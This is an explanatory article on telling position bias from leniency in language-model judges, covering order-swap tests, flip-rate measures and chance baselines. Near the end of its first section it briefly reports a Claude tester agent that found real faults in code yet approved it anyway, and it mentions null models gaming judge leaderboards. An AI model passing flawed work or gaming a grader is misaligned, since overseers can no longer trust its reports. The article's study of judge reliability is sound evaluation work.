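# Order-swap tests for telling position bias from leniency in language-model judges

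## What are position bias and leniency, and why are they confused?

A language-model judge is a large language model that evaluates answers, usually ones written by other models. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the term more broadly, as a model that assesses any object, action or decision against predefined rules, criteria or preferences. People use these judges mostly to save money, since human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which is a poor guide to the quality of a story or a set of instructions.

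Developers use judges to rank models against each other, as on leaderboards, and to label training data. To label data, a judge repeatedly picks the better of two answers, and developers use those labels to train the next model. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) adds best-of-N selection, where a model writes several answers to one question and the judge picks the one to keep. Judges also check whether a task was completed. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on records of software agents operating browsers, phones and desktop computers. The judges had to decide whether the agent had finished the task or only claimed to.

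Norman, Rivera and Hughes, in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), report hundreds of documented deployments of language-model judges. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff, in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), cite an analysis of language-processing research in which fewer than 8% of studies using one explicitly validated it against human judgment.

### The two formats

In *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), that takes n candidate answers and returns a result. In pointwise grading (n = 1), the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, or a pass or fail. In pairwise grading (n = 2), the judge sees two answers in one prompt and names the better one, or a tie if the prompt allows it.

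Gu and colleagues describe a two-option prompt (the judge must pick a winner), a three-option prompt that adds a tie, and a four-option prompt that splits the tie into "both good" and "both bad". Only the four-option prompt lets the judge indicate absolute quality. With the other two, the verdict doesn't show whether both answers were excellent or both were terrible.

### Position bias

A pairwise prompt has to put one answer before the other. The place an answer holds is its slot, first or second, and position bias is a tendency to favour a slot whatever answer stands in it. Norman and colleagues attach a number to this. They run every pair in both orders, take the share of wins that go to the first slot, and measure how far that share lies from one half. Each answer has then stood in each slot exactly once, so a judge that responded only to content would choose the first slot half the time,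 however unequal the answers were. (A share of one half doesn't prove the reverse. A judge might favour the first slot on some questions and the second on others, and the two would cancel.)

A judge's accuracy score means little unless it is measured with the answers in both orders. RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,981 pairs, always lists the better answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. Such a judge would also pass any repeatability test, because it would return the same verdict each time the prompt was rerun. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order of RewardBench's answers so that always picking the first one would no longer earn a perfect score.

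Order can matter elsewhere in a prompt too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that reordering the criteria in a grading rubric shifts scores enough to change how candidates rank. This problem is related to position bias between answers but separate, because a judge that grades an answer alone has no other answer to favour for its position.

### Leniency

Leniency is a tendency to accept or credit answers that should be rejected or marked down under the stated standard. Whether a judge is lenient therefore depends on what the standard requires. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of an answer which argues that 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because 3.8 has fewer digits. The conclusion is right, but the reasoning is nonsense. A judge that passes this answer is lenient if the standard requires sound reasoning, but correct if it requires only the right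 result.

Leniency is easy to see in pointwise grading because too many flawed answers pass. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that judges of feedback on students' code typically accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. They call this pattern "agreeableness bias". One hypothesis, which they did not test, is that training models to please people also makes them lenient graders. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites work in which some kinds of flattery and agreement increased after such training. The link to grading is unsettled, since Kim and Khashabi start *Challenging the Evaluator* from the observation that models that give in to a user's rebuttal still do well when they weigh both arguments at once.

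Even in the pointwise case, researchers measure leniency in ways that can disagree. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are sound and 20 are flawed. A careless judge passes 78 of the sound answers and 15 of the flawed ones, while a careful judge passes all 80 sound answers and one flawed one.

- Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes. That gives 15 out of 17, or 88%, for the careless judge and one out of one, or 100%, for the careful judge. The careful judge comes out as the more lenient of the two.
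- *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) compares the judge's acceptance rate with that of a human consensus. If the humans accept exactly the 80 sound answers, the careless judge is 13 points too generous and the careful one is 1 point too generous.
- The false-accept rate is the share of flawed answers that pass: 75% against 5%. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) applies the same idea to single items on a checklist, and keeps it separate from leniency, which it defines as the judge's average total minus the true total.

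A net figure such as an acceptance gap can also be zero for a judge that makes many mistakes, because wrongly passed answers offset wrongly failed ones. The false-accept rate is the most direct measure of how often flawed answers get through.

Pairwise grading has no pass mark, and a judge that overrates both answers by the same amount can return the same verdicts as a strict judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes a similar problem in essay scoring, where two judges can have the same correlation with human scores yet differ by more than a full rubric category on every competency of every essay. So a person who calls a pairwise judge lenient must mean something other than a low pass mark, and there are three possibilities.

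The usual symptom is that the worse answer wins or ties too often. An evaluator can identify this only if they know which answer is worse and the quality gap (how much better one answer is than the other by the stated standard) is wide enough for a competent judge to notice.

The judge may also declare ties too readily, which can come from caution. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs in which one answer met exactly one more requirement than the other. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer 94% of the time. With a stricter prompt it did so 50% of the time, and the lost verdicts became ties. The stricter prompt also stopped it from naming winners between answers that met the same requirements, which it had been doing in about 26% of its verdicts. The test was small, built on ten tasks, but it shows why ties should be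 counted separately. A cautious judge will declare more ties, and few people would call that caution lenient in the everyday sense.

Finally, on leaderboards that compare every model with one fixed baseline, leniency can mean that a candidate gets credit too easily against that baseline. The candidate may have a high win rate because the baseline is weak or because it exploits the judge's habits, even if the judge missed no particular flaw. Usami and colleagues point to attacks in which "null models", which make no real attempt to answer the question, reached high win rates.

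### One result, three causes

Take the most common complaint, that the worse answer wins too often. A judge sees 100 pairs, each with one sound answer and one flawed answer. It has to pick a winner, it sees each pair once, and the flawed answer always stands in the first slot. The judge credits the flawed answer in 40 of the 100 pairs. It is tempting to call this judge lenient and move on, but at least three quite different judges would produce the same total:

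- A judge that overlooks flaws. In 40 pairs it missed the flaw, or saw it and shrugged it off, and preferred the flawed answer on other grounds such as length or polish.
- A judge that follows the slot. In 60 pairs it recognised the sound answer. In the other 40 it fell back on whatever came first, which happened to be the flawed answer.
- A judge that guesses. It recognised the sound answer in only 20 pairs and picked at random in the other 80, about half of which went to the flawed answer.

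The guessing judge is much worse than its total suggests, since about 40 of its 60 correct verdicts are luck. But in all three cases, a single run gives 60 wins for the sound answer and 40 for the flawed one. Shuffling which answer comes first would help a little, because a position-biased judge's mistakes would then be concentrated in the pairs where the flawed answer was in the position the judge favours. Shuffling still wouldn't show what caused any one verdict.

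Position bias and leniency can also affect the same comparison. A judge that overlooks a flaw in one answer may rate both answers as equally good, but it must still choose one if the prompt forbids ties. If it chooses by position, leniency explains why it missed the flaw, and position bias explains only which answer it picked.

Slot-following and guessing are both real possibilities, and in practice they can occur separately. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which had models compare edited images, qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs when the two images were swapped, but on only 10.5% when it received the same prompt again. Chance alone can't account for a difference that large. As for guessing, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes how a judge's pairwise verdicts can look decisive even when its separate scores for the same two answers barely differ, which leaves little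 basis for a forced choice between them.

This confusion can also arise in real studies. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined whether a judge's preferences depend on the family of models it belongs to. A panel made up only of the model Gemma disagreed with a balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, which could look like an extreme family bias. But when the two answers were swapped, Gemma's winner changed in 78.8% of pairs, and the study's model of slot-following implies that about 88% of its choices in a single order went to whichever answer came first. The disagreement therefore had little to do with family. Researchers studying leniency could have misread the same verdicts just as easily.

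### Why the cause matters

The remedies differ. If the slot decided the 40 verdicts, running each pair in both orders, as the 2023 MT-Bench study proposed, can expose the effect and take away the slot's advantage. If a low standard decided them, reordering does nothing, because the flawed answer wins from either slot. (Reordering doesn't help a guessing judge see any better either. That calls for a more capable judge, or for pairs with a wider quality gap.)

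The wording of the prompt, the examples in it and the choice of judge do affect the standard applied. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models mark answers as correct or incorrect, detailed prompts lowered leniency, as they define it, by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the model shifted it by up to 56.1 points, while accuracy barely changed. Examples can also make a judge more lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, a set of examples skewed toward acceptance raised the judge's acceptance rate to 20 to 30 points above the human consensus, though an equal skew toward rejection did not lower it. In *SLMJury* (2026), an instruction to give partial credit led LLaMA-3.1-8B to accept wrong solutions whose reasoning looked plausible.

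An engineer at Anthropic encountered leniency in 2026 while building a system in which one Claude agent wrote software and another tested it. In early runs, the tester would find real faults, conclude that they were no big deal, and approve the work anyway. It was grading one application at a time, so there was no order to swap. The engineer read the tester's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its prompt to address them. The grading was reasonable after several rounds of this.

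## How is an order-swap test run, and what do its two verdicts show?

An order-swap test runs the same comparison twice, with the two answers exchanged for the second run. If content alone decides the verdict, the same answer wins both times. The test is easy to run because it needs no human labels or known correct answer, but without them it can only show whether a judge is consistent, not whether it is correct.

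Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers does not replace the swap test. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 not to let the order affect its judgment, but its result still changed on 37 of 80 questions when they swapped the answers.

### The procedure

Take one question and two answers to it, A and B.

1. Fix the prompt and every setting. Usami and colleagues treat a judge as a bundle of model weights, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, parser (the code that reads the verdict out of the judge's reply) and serving software. A change to any of these makes it a different judge.
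2. Send the two orders as separate calls, with A first in run 1 and B first in run 2. In a single conversation the judge could see its earlier verdict and simply stick to it.
3. Translate each verdict from a slot into an answer. "First" means A in run 1 and B in run 2.
4. Record any reply without a readable verdict as invalid, not as a tie. Then sort only the pairs that have one valid verdict from each run.

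The answer options count as a setting too. *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) reports a small calibration test in which 20 judges compared three answers to the same personal dilemma. When the judges could say only which answer was better, they were consistent across the two orders 91% of the time on average. When they also had to say whether their preference was strong or slight, the figure fell to 80%. The researchers ignored preference strength when checking consistency, so the finer scale must have affected the verdicts themselves. Both figures are rough, since the test used only three answers.

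If the provider updates the model between run 1 and run 2, the update will look like a position effect. Alternating the two orders is a simple precaution. Usami and colleagues warn that this kind of drift could have affected their first study, which followed a fixed schedule. In a later study, they spread the calls over twelve blocks of time.

In the usual swap, the labels stay with the positions, so whichever answer comes first is labelled "Assistant 1". The test therefore can't distinguish a judge that favours the first position from one that favours the label "Assistant 1". For most purposes this doesn't matter, because the label and the position go together whenever people use the judge.

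Invalid outputs can make a test's result unreliable without anyone noticing. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran 15 judges on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Gemini-1.5-Flash had the highest consistency, at 0.92, but 96% of its judgments had failed, so the researchers rightly discarded the score, which was based on the remaining 4%.

Smaller losses also change the sample. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) kept a pair only if both orders produced valid output. This left 2,396 of 2,400 comparisons for Qwen3-8B and 1,831 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama reached a verdict in 99.4% of its outputs but often broke the required three-line format, so a less strict parser would have kept many more pairs. Usami and colleagues set a judge aside if more than 1% of its outputs are invalid. Devstral Small 2 exceeded that limit, with 211 invalid outputs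 out of 612, all of them verdicts wrapped in code formatting. Counting those as ties would have made the model look indecisive because of its formatting.

### Comparing slots instead of answers

It is easy to skip step 3 by accident. The judge prints "first" or "second" each time, and the scoring code checks whether the two words match. The result is then exactly backwards:

| Run 1 (A first) | Run 2 (B first) | Do the words match? | Winner | What happened |
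|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | first | yes | A, then B | flip |
| first | second | no | A both times | stable preference |

This code would give a perfect score to a judge that always chose the first slot and zero to a judge that always chose the same answer in both orders. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model answers, gives the correct rule that a stable judge's A and B labels should reverse after the swap and its ties should stay ties.

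Suppose a judge has stable preferences on 80 of 100 pairs and flips on the other 20. The faulty code reports 20% agreement, which is odd enough that someone would probably investigate. If the judge is stable on 55 pairs and flips on 45, the code reports 45% agreement, and nobody will suspect an error. An easy check is to run the code on an invented judge that always prints "first". The code should report a flip on every pair.

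Published papers make this mistake easier because they use the letters A and B differently. Shaik and colleagues use A for one particular answer in either position, but in Zhao and colleagues' table of outcomes A is whichever answer comes first, so "A, then A" is a flip.

### The nine outcomes

If the prompt allows ties, each run has three possible verdicts and the two runs have nine combinations.

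| Run 1 (A first) | Run 2 (B first) | Winners | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | second | A, A | stable preference |
| second | first | B, B | stable preference |
| first | first | A, B | first-first flip |
| second | second | B, A | second-second flip |
| tie | tie | none | stable tie |
| first | tie | A, none | one-sided tie, first slot |
| tie | first | none, B | one-sided tie, first slot |
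| second | tie | B, none | one-sided tie, second slot |
| tie | second | none, A | one-sided tie, second slot |

A stable preference means that the order didn't decide the winner, though it may still have influenced the judge. The winner can also be the worse answer. Shaik and colleagues tested four small judges on JudgeBench, where each pair has a reference verdict. On the pairs without a flip, the judges agreed with the reference only 60–69% of the time. So in roughly a third of the stable preferences, the wrong answer won in both orders, and position bias can't explain those errors.

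If a pair has one correct answer and a judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped, exactly one of its two verdicts is right. Its accuracy on such pairs in a single order was 47–51%, about the same as chance.

A single flip reveals little about the judge, because it may be chance or a reaction to the order of those two particular answers. A large surplus of one kind of flip is more informative. *BayesJudge* (2026) sorts the order-sensitive verdicts of three judges that compared summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more even, with 68 second-second flips and 38 first-first flips among 142 pairs. (The remaining pairs fit neither pattern.)

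One-sided ties are the hardest to interpret. Suppose A wins when it comes first, and the judge declares a tie when A comes second. A slight preference for A combined with a slight preference for the first slot would produce this result, because the two add up when A is first and cancel when A is second. A judge with no slot preference could also produce it if its verdict varies between "A is slightly better" and "tie". Zhao and colleagues count every one-sided tie as inconsistent and attribute it to the slot that won. This convention is reasonable, but a one-sided tie is as much evidence of a preference for the winning answer as for the winning slot.

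A tie in both orders shows no effect of order. The judge may have rated the answers equally good, or it may declare nearly every pair a tie.

### The measures

Among N valid pairs, let W be the number of stable preferences (the same winner twice), F the first-first flips, S the second-second flips, T the stable ties and O the one-sided ties.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Position consistency | (W + T) / N |
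| Flip rate | (F + S) / (W + F + S) |
| Conflict rate | (F + S + O) / N |
| First-slot rate | wins for the first slot / all wins, over both runs |
| Preference fairness | (S − F) / N |
| Share decided in both orders | (W + F + S) / N |

Position consistency and the conflict rate always add up to one. If the prompt forbids ties, the judge picks a winner for every pair in both orders, so the flip rate equals the conflict rate.

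Names for these measures vary between papers, so it helps to check the formula before comparing numbers. Shi and colleagues define position consistency as the share of valid pairs in which the judge prefers the same answer each time, which doesn't specify how to count stable ties. Zhao and colleagues explicitly count stable ties as consistent. The conflict rate comes from Wang and colleagues, who count any change of result, including a change from a win to a tie. Norman and colleagues use "position flip rate" for the share of items on which the verdict changes after a swap. *The Coin Flip Judge?* defines "flip rate" as one minus the share of the most common verdict when the judge receives the same prompt many times, without a swap.

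Preference fairness, which Shi and colleagues introduced, looks more complicated than it is. They wanted to fix a problem with an older measure, which took each kind of flip as a share of all flips. Under that measure, a judge that flipped on only two pairs in 100, both times towards the second slot, would look 100% biased. So they multiply the number of each kind of flip by its share of all flips, and subtract:

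S × S/(F + S) − F × F/(F + S) = (S² − F²)/(F + S) = S − F

The shares cancel, leaving the number of second-second flips minus the number of first-first flips. Shi and colleagues then rescale this difference, in effect dividing it by N, so that it runs from −1, where every pair is a first-first flip, to +1, where every pair is a second-second flip. A score of zero means that the two kinds of flip are equally common.

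When the prompt forbids ties, the first-slot rate gives the same information as preference fairness. Each stable preference adds one win for each slot, a first-first flip adds two for the first slot, and a second-second flip adds two for the second. The rate is therefore 1/2 + (F − S)/(2N), where F and S are the numbers of first-first and second-second flips among N pairs, and preference fairness is one minus twice that rate. Norman and colleagues report the distance of the first-slot rate from one half, which would be half the size of preference fairness and have no sign, so reporting it alongside preference fairness adds very little.

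### How each measure misleads alone

Here are four invented judges, each with 100 pairs. In the tie-prone judge's one-sided ties, the winner always stood in the first slot.

| Judge | W | F | S | T | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans to the first slot | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leans both ways | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Tie-prone | 19 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Almost always ties | 4 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 0 |

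The measures come out as follows.

| Judge | Consistency | Flip rate | Conflict rate | First-slot rate | Preference fairness | Decided in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans to the first slot | 60% | 40% | 40% | 70% | −0.40 | 100% |
| Leans both ways | 60% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Tie-prone | 59% | 5% | 41% | 76% | −0.01 | 20% |
| Almost always ties | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.00 | 4% |

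Consistency, flip rate and conflict rate don't show which slot a judge favors. All three are identical for the judge that leans to the first slot and the one that leans both ways. Real judges with similar consistency can also lean in different directions. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, which allowed no ties, qwen1.5-32B was consistent on 23.5% of pairs and qwen1.5-72B on 26.9%. But the smaller model chose the first slot both times in 75.5% of pairs, while the larger one chose the second slot both times in 72.7%. Their first-slot rates work out at about 87% and 14%.

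Shi and colleagues' results on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, give a less extreme example. Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5-Turbo were both 70% consistent, but Claude's preference fairness was 0.22 and GPT-3.5's was 0.06. By the formula above, for every 100 pairs, Claude's 30 inconsistent pairs split roughly 26 to 4 in favour of the second slot, and GPT-3.5's split 18 to 12.

The first-slot rate and preference fairness have the opposite weakness. Both look perfect for the judge that favors the first slot in some pairs and the second in others, even though the order decided the winner in 40 of its 100 pairs.

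Comparing a model's win rate from each slot can fail for a related reason. The difference in wins gives only a minimum for the number of results that change when the answers are swapped. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna-13B with Alpaca-13B, two small open models, Wang and colleagues found that Vicuna won 92.5% of the time from either slot, even though the result changed on four of the 80 questions. Either Vicuna gained as many wins as it lost, or the changes were between a tie and a loss. Against ChatGPT's answers, Vicuna won 41 questions from the first slot and 19 from the second, a difference of 22, but 37 results changed.

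Ties are the biggest problem for the flip rate. The tie-prone judge has a flip rate of only 5%, but the order affected 41 of its 100 pairs, about as many as for the judges with a 40% flip rate. Its flip rate covers only the 20 pairs on which it named a winner in both orders. It leaves out 40 others on which the judge picked the first slot in one order and declared a tie in the other. The judge's preference fairness also depends on how these one-sided ties are counted. The table's score of −0.01 counts only full flips, and it becomes −0.41 if one-sided ties count towards the slot that won.

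The judge that almost always declares a tie is perfectly consistent but nearly useless, because it decided only four pairs. Any flip rate should therefore be reported with the share of pairs decided in both orders. That share can also mislead on its own, because it is 100% for a judge that always picks the first slot.

I would be wary of any short list of headline numbers. The five counts take up no more space than two or three rates, and a reader can calculate every measure from them except the first-slot rate, which also requires splitting the one-sided ties by slot. How to treat a flipped pair when computing a win rate is a separate choice.

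### Flips depend on the quality gap

A flip rate depends on both the judge and the pairs of answers it compares. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4's verdicts conflicted after the swap in 46.3% of comparisons between Vicuna and ChatGPT, but in only 5.0% of those between Vicuna and the weaker Alpaca. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 82.5% and 52.5%. The researchers suggest that a large difference in quality outweighs the effect of position. They also grouped the pairs by the difference between the two answers' scores on a ten-point scale. GPT-4's results depended heavily on order when the scores were within one point of each other and were fairly stable when they differed by three or more.

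Shi and colleagues found the same pattern across more than 150,000 judgments. Every judge became more consistent as the quality gap between the answers widened, and prompt length made very little difference.

But part of this pattern follows from how they measured the gap. They took a model's win rate against a baseline, counted each tie or inconsistent pair as half a win, and used the distance from one half as the quality gap. A judge that flips on every pair will always produce a gap of zero, however unequal the answers are. A win rate of 90% is possible only if at least 80% of the pairs are stable preferences, so a wide gap requires high consistency. Wang and colleagues' score gap also seems to rest on a judge's own scores, so it isn't independent evidence of quality either.

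Usami and colleagues avoided the problem by building the gap into the answers. The better answer in each pair met one to five more requirements than the other, and the judges saw every pair in both orders. When the gap was one requirement, Llama-3.1-8B chose the better answer in 61% of its verdicts. A judge that always picked the same slot would have scored 50%. When the gap was five requirements, it chose the better answer every time, so swapping the order never changed its verdict. The test was small, but it supports the claim that a wide enough gap can overcome a strong slot preference.

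It follows that flip rates from different sets of pairs aren't comparable. A judge can look much steadier simply because its pairs were easier.

The direction of the bias is less predictable. In Shi and colleagues' data, preference fairness on MT-Bench stayed near zero for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whatever the gap, but varied with the gap for Claude-3-Opus and Claude-3-Sonnet. It also changed between benchmarks for Claude-3.5-Sonnet, which scored 0.01 on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench, so a judge that shows no slot preference on one kind of task may have a clear one on another.

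### When the two answers are equally good

Position effects are easiest to see when both answers are equally good, because any winner the judge picks is then a false preference. Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs in which both answers met the same requirements in different words and differed in length by at most five words.

They split the rate of non-tie verdicts into three parts:

non-tie rate = stable preferences + same-slot choices + ½ × one-sided ties

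Each term on the right is a share of all pairs. The formula follows from counting the two verdicts for each pair. The judge picks a winner in both verdicts for a stable preference or a flip, in one for a one-sided tie, and in neither for a stable tie. The formula holds for any set of pairs with valid outputs, but if the answers were unequal, the stable preferences would include correct verdicts.

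| Judge | Stable preference | Same slot twice | One-sided tie | Stable tie | Non-tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 25.8% |

For Qwen2.5-32B, for example, the sum is 0 + 5 + 10.5 = 15.5 out of 60, or 25.8%.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B have almost the same non-tie rate for quite different reasons. Llama followed the slot in nearly every pair. Qwen2.5-14B did so in about half, and in 27 others it preferred the same answer from both slots. Something in the wording must have attracted it, possibly even a real difference in quality that the list of requirements left out. Averaging over the two orders would cancel Llama's preferences almost entirely, but it would leave those 27 untouched. (When both answers were the same non-blank text, all three judges declared a tie every time,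 so on ordinary text even Llama followed the slot only when the wording differed.)

A flip rate can mislead badly when ties are common. Qwen2.5-32B chose the same slot twice in only five pairs, by far the fewest of the three judges, but those were the only pairs in which it named a winner both times. Its flip rate is therefore 100%, compared with 97% for Llama and 54% for Qwen2.5-14B.

Judges don't always prefer one of two equal answers. Usami and colleagues later gave three newer judges 96 pairs of programs that were written differently but returned the same output on every input in a fixed range. All three judges called a tie in both orders on all 96 pairs. The judges, the instructions and the type of task had all changed since the earlier test, so the improvement can't be credited to better judges alone.

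## How much of a flip rate is chance rather than position?

A judge can flip on a pair even if the order has no effect on its verdict. Most judges generate text partly at random, so on a close pair the same prompt can produce different winners on different runs. An ordinary order-swap test runs the judge only once per order, so it can't distinguish flips caused by position from flips caused by chance.

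### How often chance alone produces a flip

Take two answers, X and Y, and a prompt that forbids ties. Let p₁ be the probability that X wins when it comes first, and p₂ the probability that X wins when it comes second. The difference p₁ − p₂ is the slot effect, or how much X gains from standing first. A judge without position bias on this pair has p₁ = p₂, but that shared value can be anything from 0 to 1. If the two calls are independent, there are four outcomes:

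| Winner with X first | Winner with X second | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | stable preference for X | p₁p₂ |
| Y | Y | stable preference for Y | (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) |
| X | Y | first-first flip | p₁(1 − p₂) |
| Y | X | second-second flip | (1 − p₁)p₂ |

Adding the last two rows gives the flip rate, and subtracting them gives the slot effect:

flip rate = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂

first-first flips − second-second flips = p₁ − p₂

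If X wins 70% of the time from either slot, there is no position bias, but the flip rate is still 0.7 + 0.7 − (2 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 42%.

Chance alone can't push the expected flip rate above 50%, which it reaches when p₁ = p₂ = 0.5. A rate well above that, such as the 78.8% for Gemma in *Who Judges Matters*, has to involve the slot. Below 50%, the rate alone leaves the cause open. Here are three invented sets of pairs that all have a flip rate of 42%:

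| Set of pairs | p₁ and p₂ | First-first flips | Second-second flips | Changes when the same order is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 0.7 and 0.7 | 21% | 21% | 42% |
| First slot helps | 0.9 and 0.6 | 36% | 6% | 33% |
| Opposite slot effects | 0.9 and 0.6 in half the pairs, 0.6 and 0.9 in the rest | 21% | 21% | 33% |

Comparing the two kinds of flip identifies the second set, but doesn't distinguish the third from the first, because the third set's opposite slot effects cancel out. The last column separates those two, so a test needs repeats as well as swaps.

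### Comparing swaps with repeats

Two calls with X first disagree with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and two calls with X second disagree with probability 2p₂(1 − p₂). The average of these is the chance baseline. Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves something simple:

p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂ − [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] = (p₁ − p₂)²

So the changes beyond chance equal the square of the slot effect. A square can't be negative, so opposite effects on different pairs add up instead of cancelling. The drawback is that the result is harder to interpret. An excess of 9 points could mean a slot effect of 0.3 on every pair, or a judge that follows the slot completely on 9% of pairs and never on the others. (If the prompt allows ties, the subtraction still works as a test, as long as any change to or from a tie counts as a change in both rates.)

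The smallest useful design makes two calls in each order, or four per pair. Repeating only one order takes fewer calls but can mislead badly on a particular pair. Suppose X always wins from the first slot and wins 60% of the time from the second, so 40% of swaps change the winner. Repeating the order with X first never changes the winner, while repeating the order with X second changes it 48% of the time. Subtracting the repeat rate from the swap rate therefore gives an excess of 40 points if the tester repeats only the first order and −8 if they repeat only the second. Repeating both gives an average repeat rate of 24% and an excess of 16 points.

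Such lopsided pairs seem to be common. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) ran three models on five datasets and repeated each order 12 times. At least one of the two orders gave the same winner all 12 times for all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers suggest that a judge's verdict is steady when its position bias favours the answer it already prefers, and varies when the bias favours the other answer. They also found that one model could lean towards the first slot on some pairs and the second on others within a single dataset, so the cancelling in the invented example does happen.

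Caching can make a judge appear more position-biased than it is. If the provider returns a stored reply when it receives the same prompt again, repeats will look steadier than they are. The swapped prompt is a different text, so it still gets a fresh reply. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, suggests adding a short meaningless string to each prompt to prevent this.

### What remains after subtracting chance

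*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) applied this kind of correction to 15 judges. Seven were ordinary language-model judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026. The other eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option in a single pass and write no text. The position test used 439 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Every judge received the original prompt twice and the swapped prompt once, and could not declare a tie. The "excess" is the share of verdicts that changed after the swap minus the share that changed on the repeat.

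These are the results for the seven language models and four of the typed decision models, per 100 pairs:

| Judge | Changed on repeat | Changed on swap | Excess (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 41 | 37 (32 to 42) |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 26 | 21 (17 to 25) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 5 | 3 (1 to 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 7 | 3 (1 to 6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 4 | 1 (−1 to 3) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 15 | 6 (2 to 10) |
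| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 15 | 6 (2 to 9) |
| Jev 1.13 (typed) | 2 | 10 | 8 (6 to 11) |
| Perplexity Decider (typed) | 0 | 8 | 8 (5 to 10) |
| Clef (typed) | 0 | 14 | 14 (11 to 17) |
| Tev1 4B (typed) | 0 | 24 | 24 (20 to 29) |

The baseline changes how some of these judges compare. Clef is built on Qwen3.8-27B, and the two change almost the same number of verdicts after a swap, so they look equally position-biased by raw flip rate. But when the order stays the same, Qwen still changes 9 in 100 verdicts, while Clef changes none. Chance could therefore explain more than half of Qwen's changes after a swap, but none of Clef's.

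Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the whole interval lies above 5 in 100. By that rule, all eight typed models and both judges from 2024 have a position bias, and none of the 2026 language models does. Position still had a small effect on the newer judges, and the excess was statistically significant for all of them except Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The researchers repeated only the original order, the shortcut criticised above, but they shuffled the pairs so that the better answer came first in half of them. Under the model with p₁ and p₂, the errors cancel on average when the order to repeat is chosen at random, so the figure for a whole set is sound even if the figure for a single pair is not.

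The excess over the baseline also tends to understate how many verdicts the swap affects. Suppose chance changes 10 verdicts in 100 and the swap, acting independently, changes 20. About 2 verdicts change twice, back to where they started, which leaves 18 changed by the swap alone and 8 by chance alone. Subtracting the baseline of 10 from this total of 26 gives 16 instead of 20. The researchers estimate this shortfall at about 18% for judges as noisy as Qwen and Haiku, but it hardly matters for the steadier judges.

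### Testing the direction of the flips

Many existing swap tests include no repeats, so no one can compute a chance baseline for them. Their flips can still show whether the judge favours one slot overall. If p₁ = p₂ on every pair, first-first and second-second flips are equally likely, even if some pairs are closer than others, so the flips should split between the two types like tosses of a fair coin.

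The sign test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. McNemar's test is the usual approximation for larger samples. With F first-first flips and S second-second flips, its statistic is

(F − S)² / (F + S)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Stable preferences don't enter the calculation. With 20 flips, a split of 15 to 5 is significant under the exact sign test and 14 to 6 is not. With five flips or fewer, no split is.

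In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o-mini had 273 second-second flips and 27 first-first flips, a split that is very unlikely to be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's split of 68 to 38 is also unlikely to be chance (McNemar's statistic is 900/106, or about 8.5, and p is roughly 0.005 by the sign test). Yet the study's own statistical model, which estimates the size of the effect, puts DeepSeek's position dependence near zero. Both results can be right, because a test with enough flips will detect a position bias too small to matter.

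The test assumes that the pairs are independent. Counting ten repeats of one pair as ten pairs makes a result look far more certain than it is. Usami and colleagues avoid this by treating the task, rather than the individual call, as the unit of sampling.

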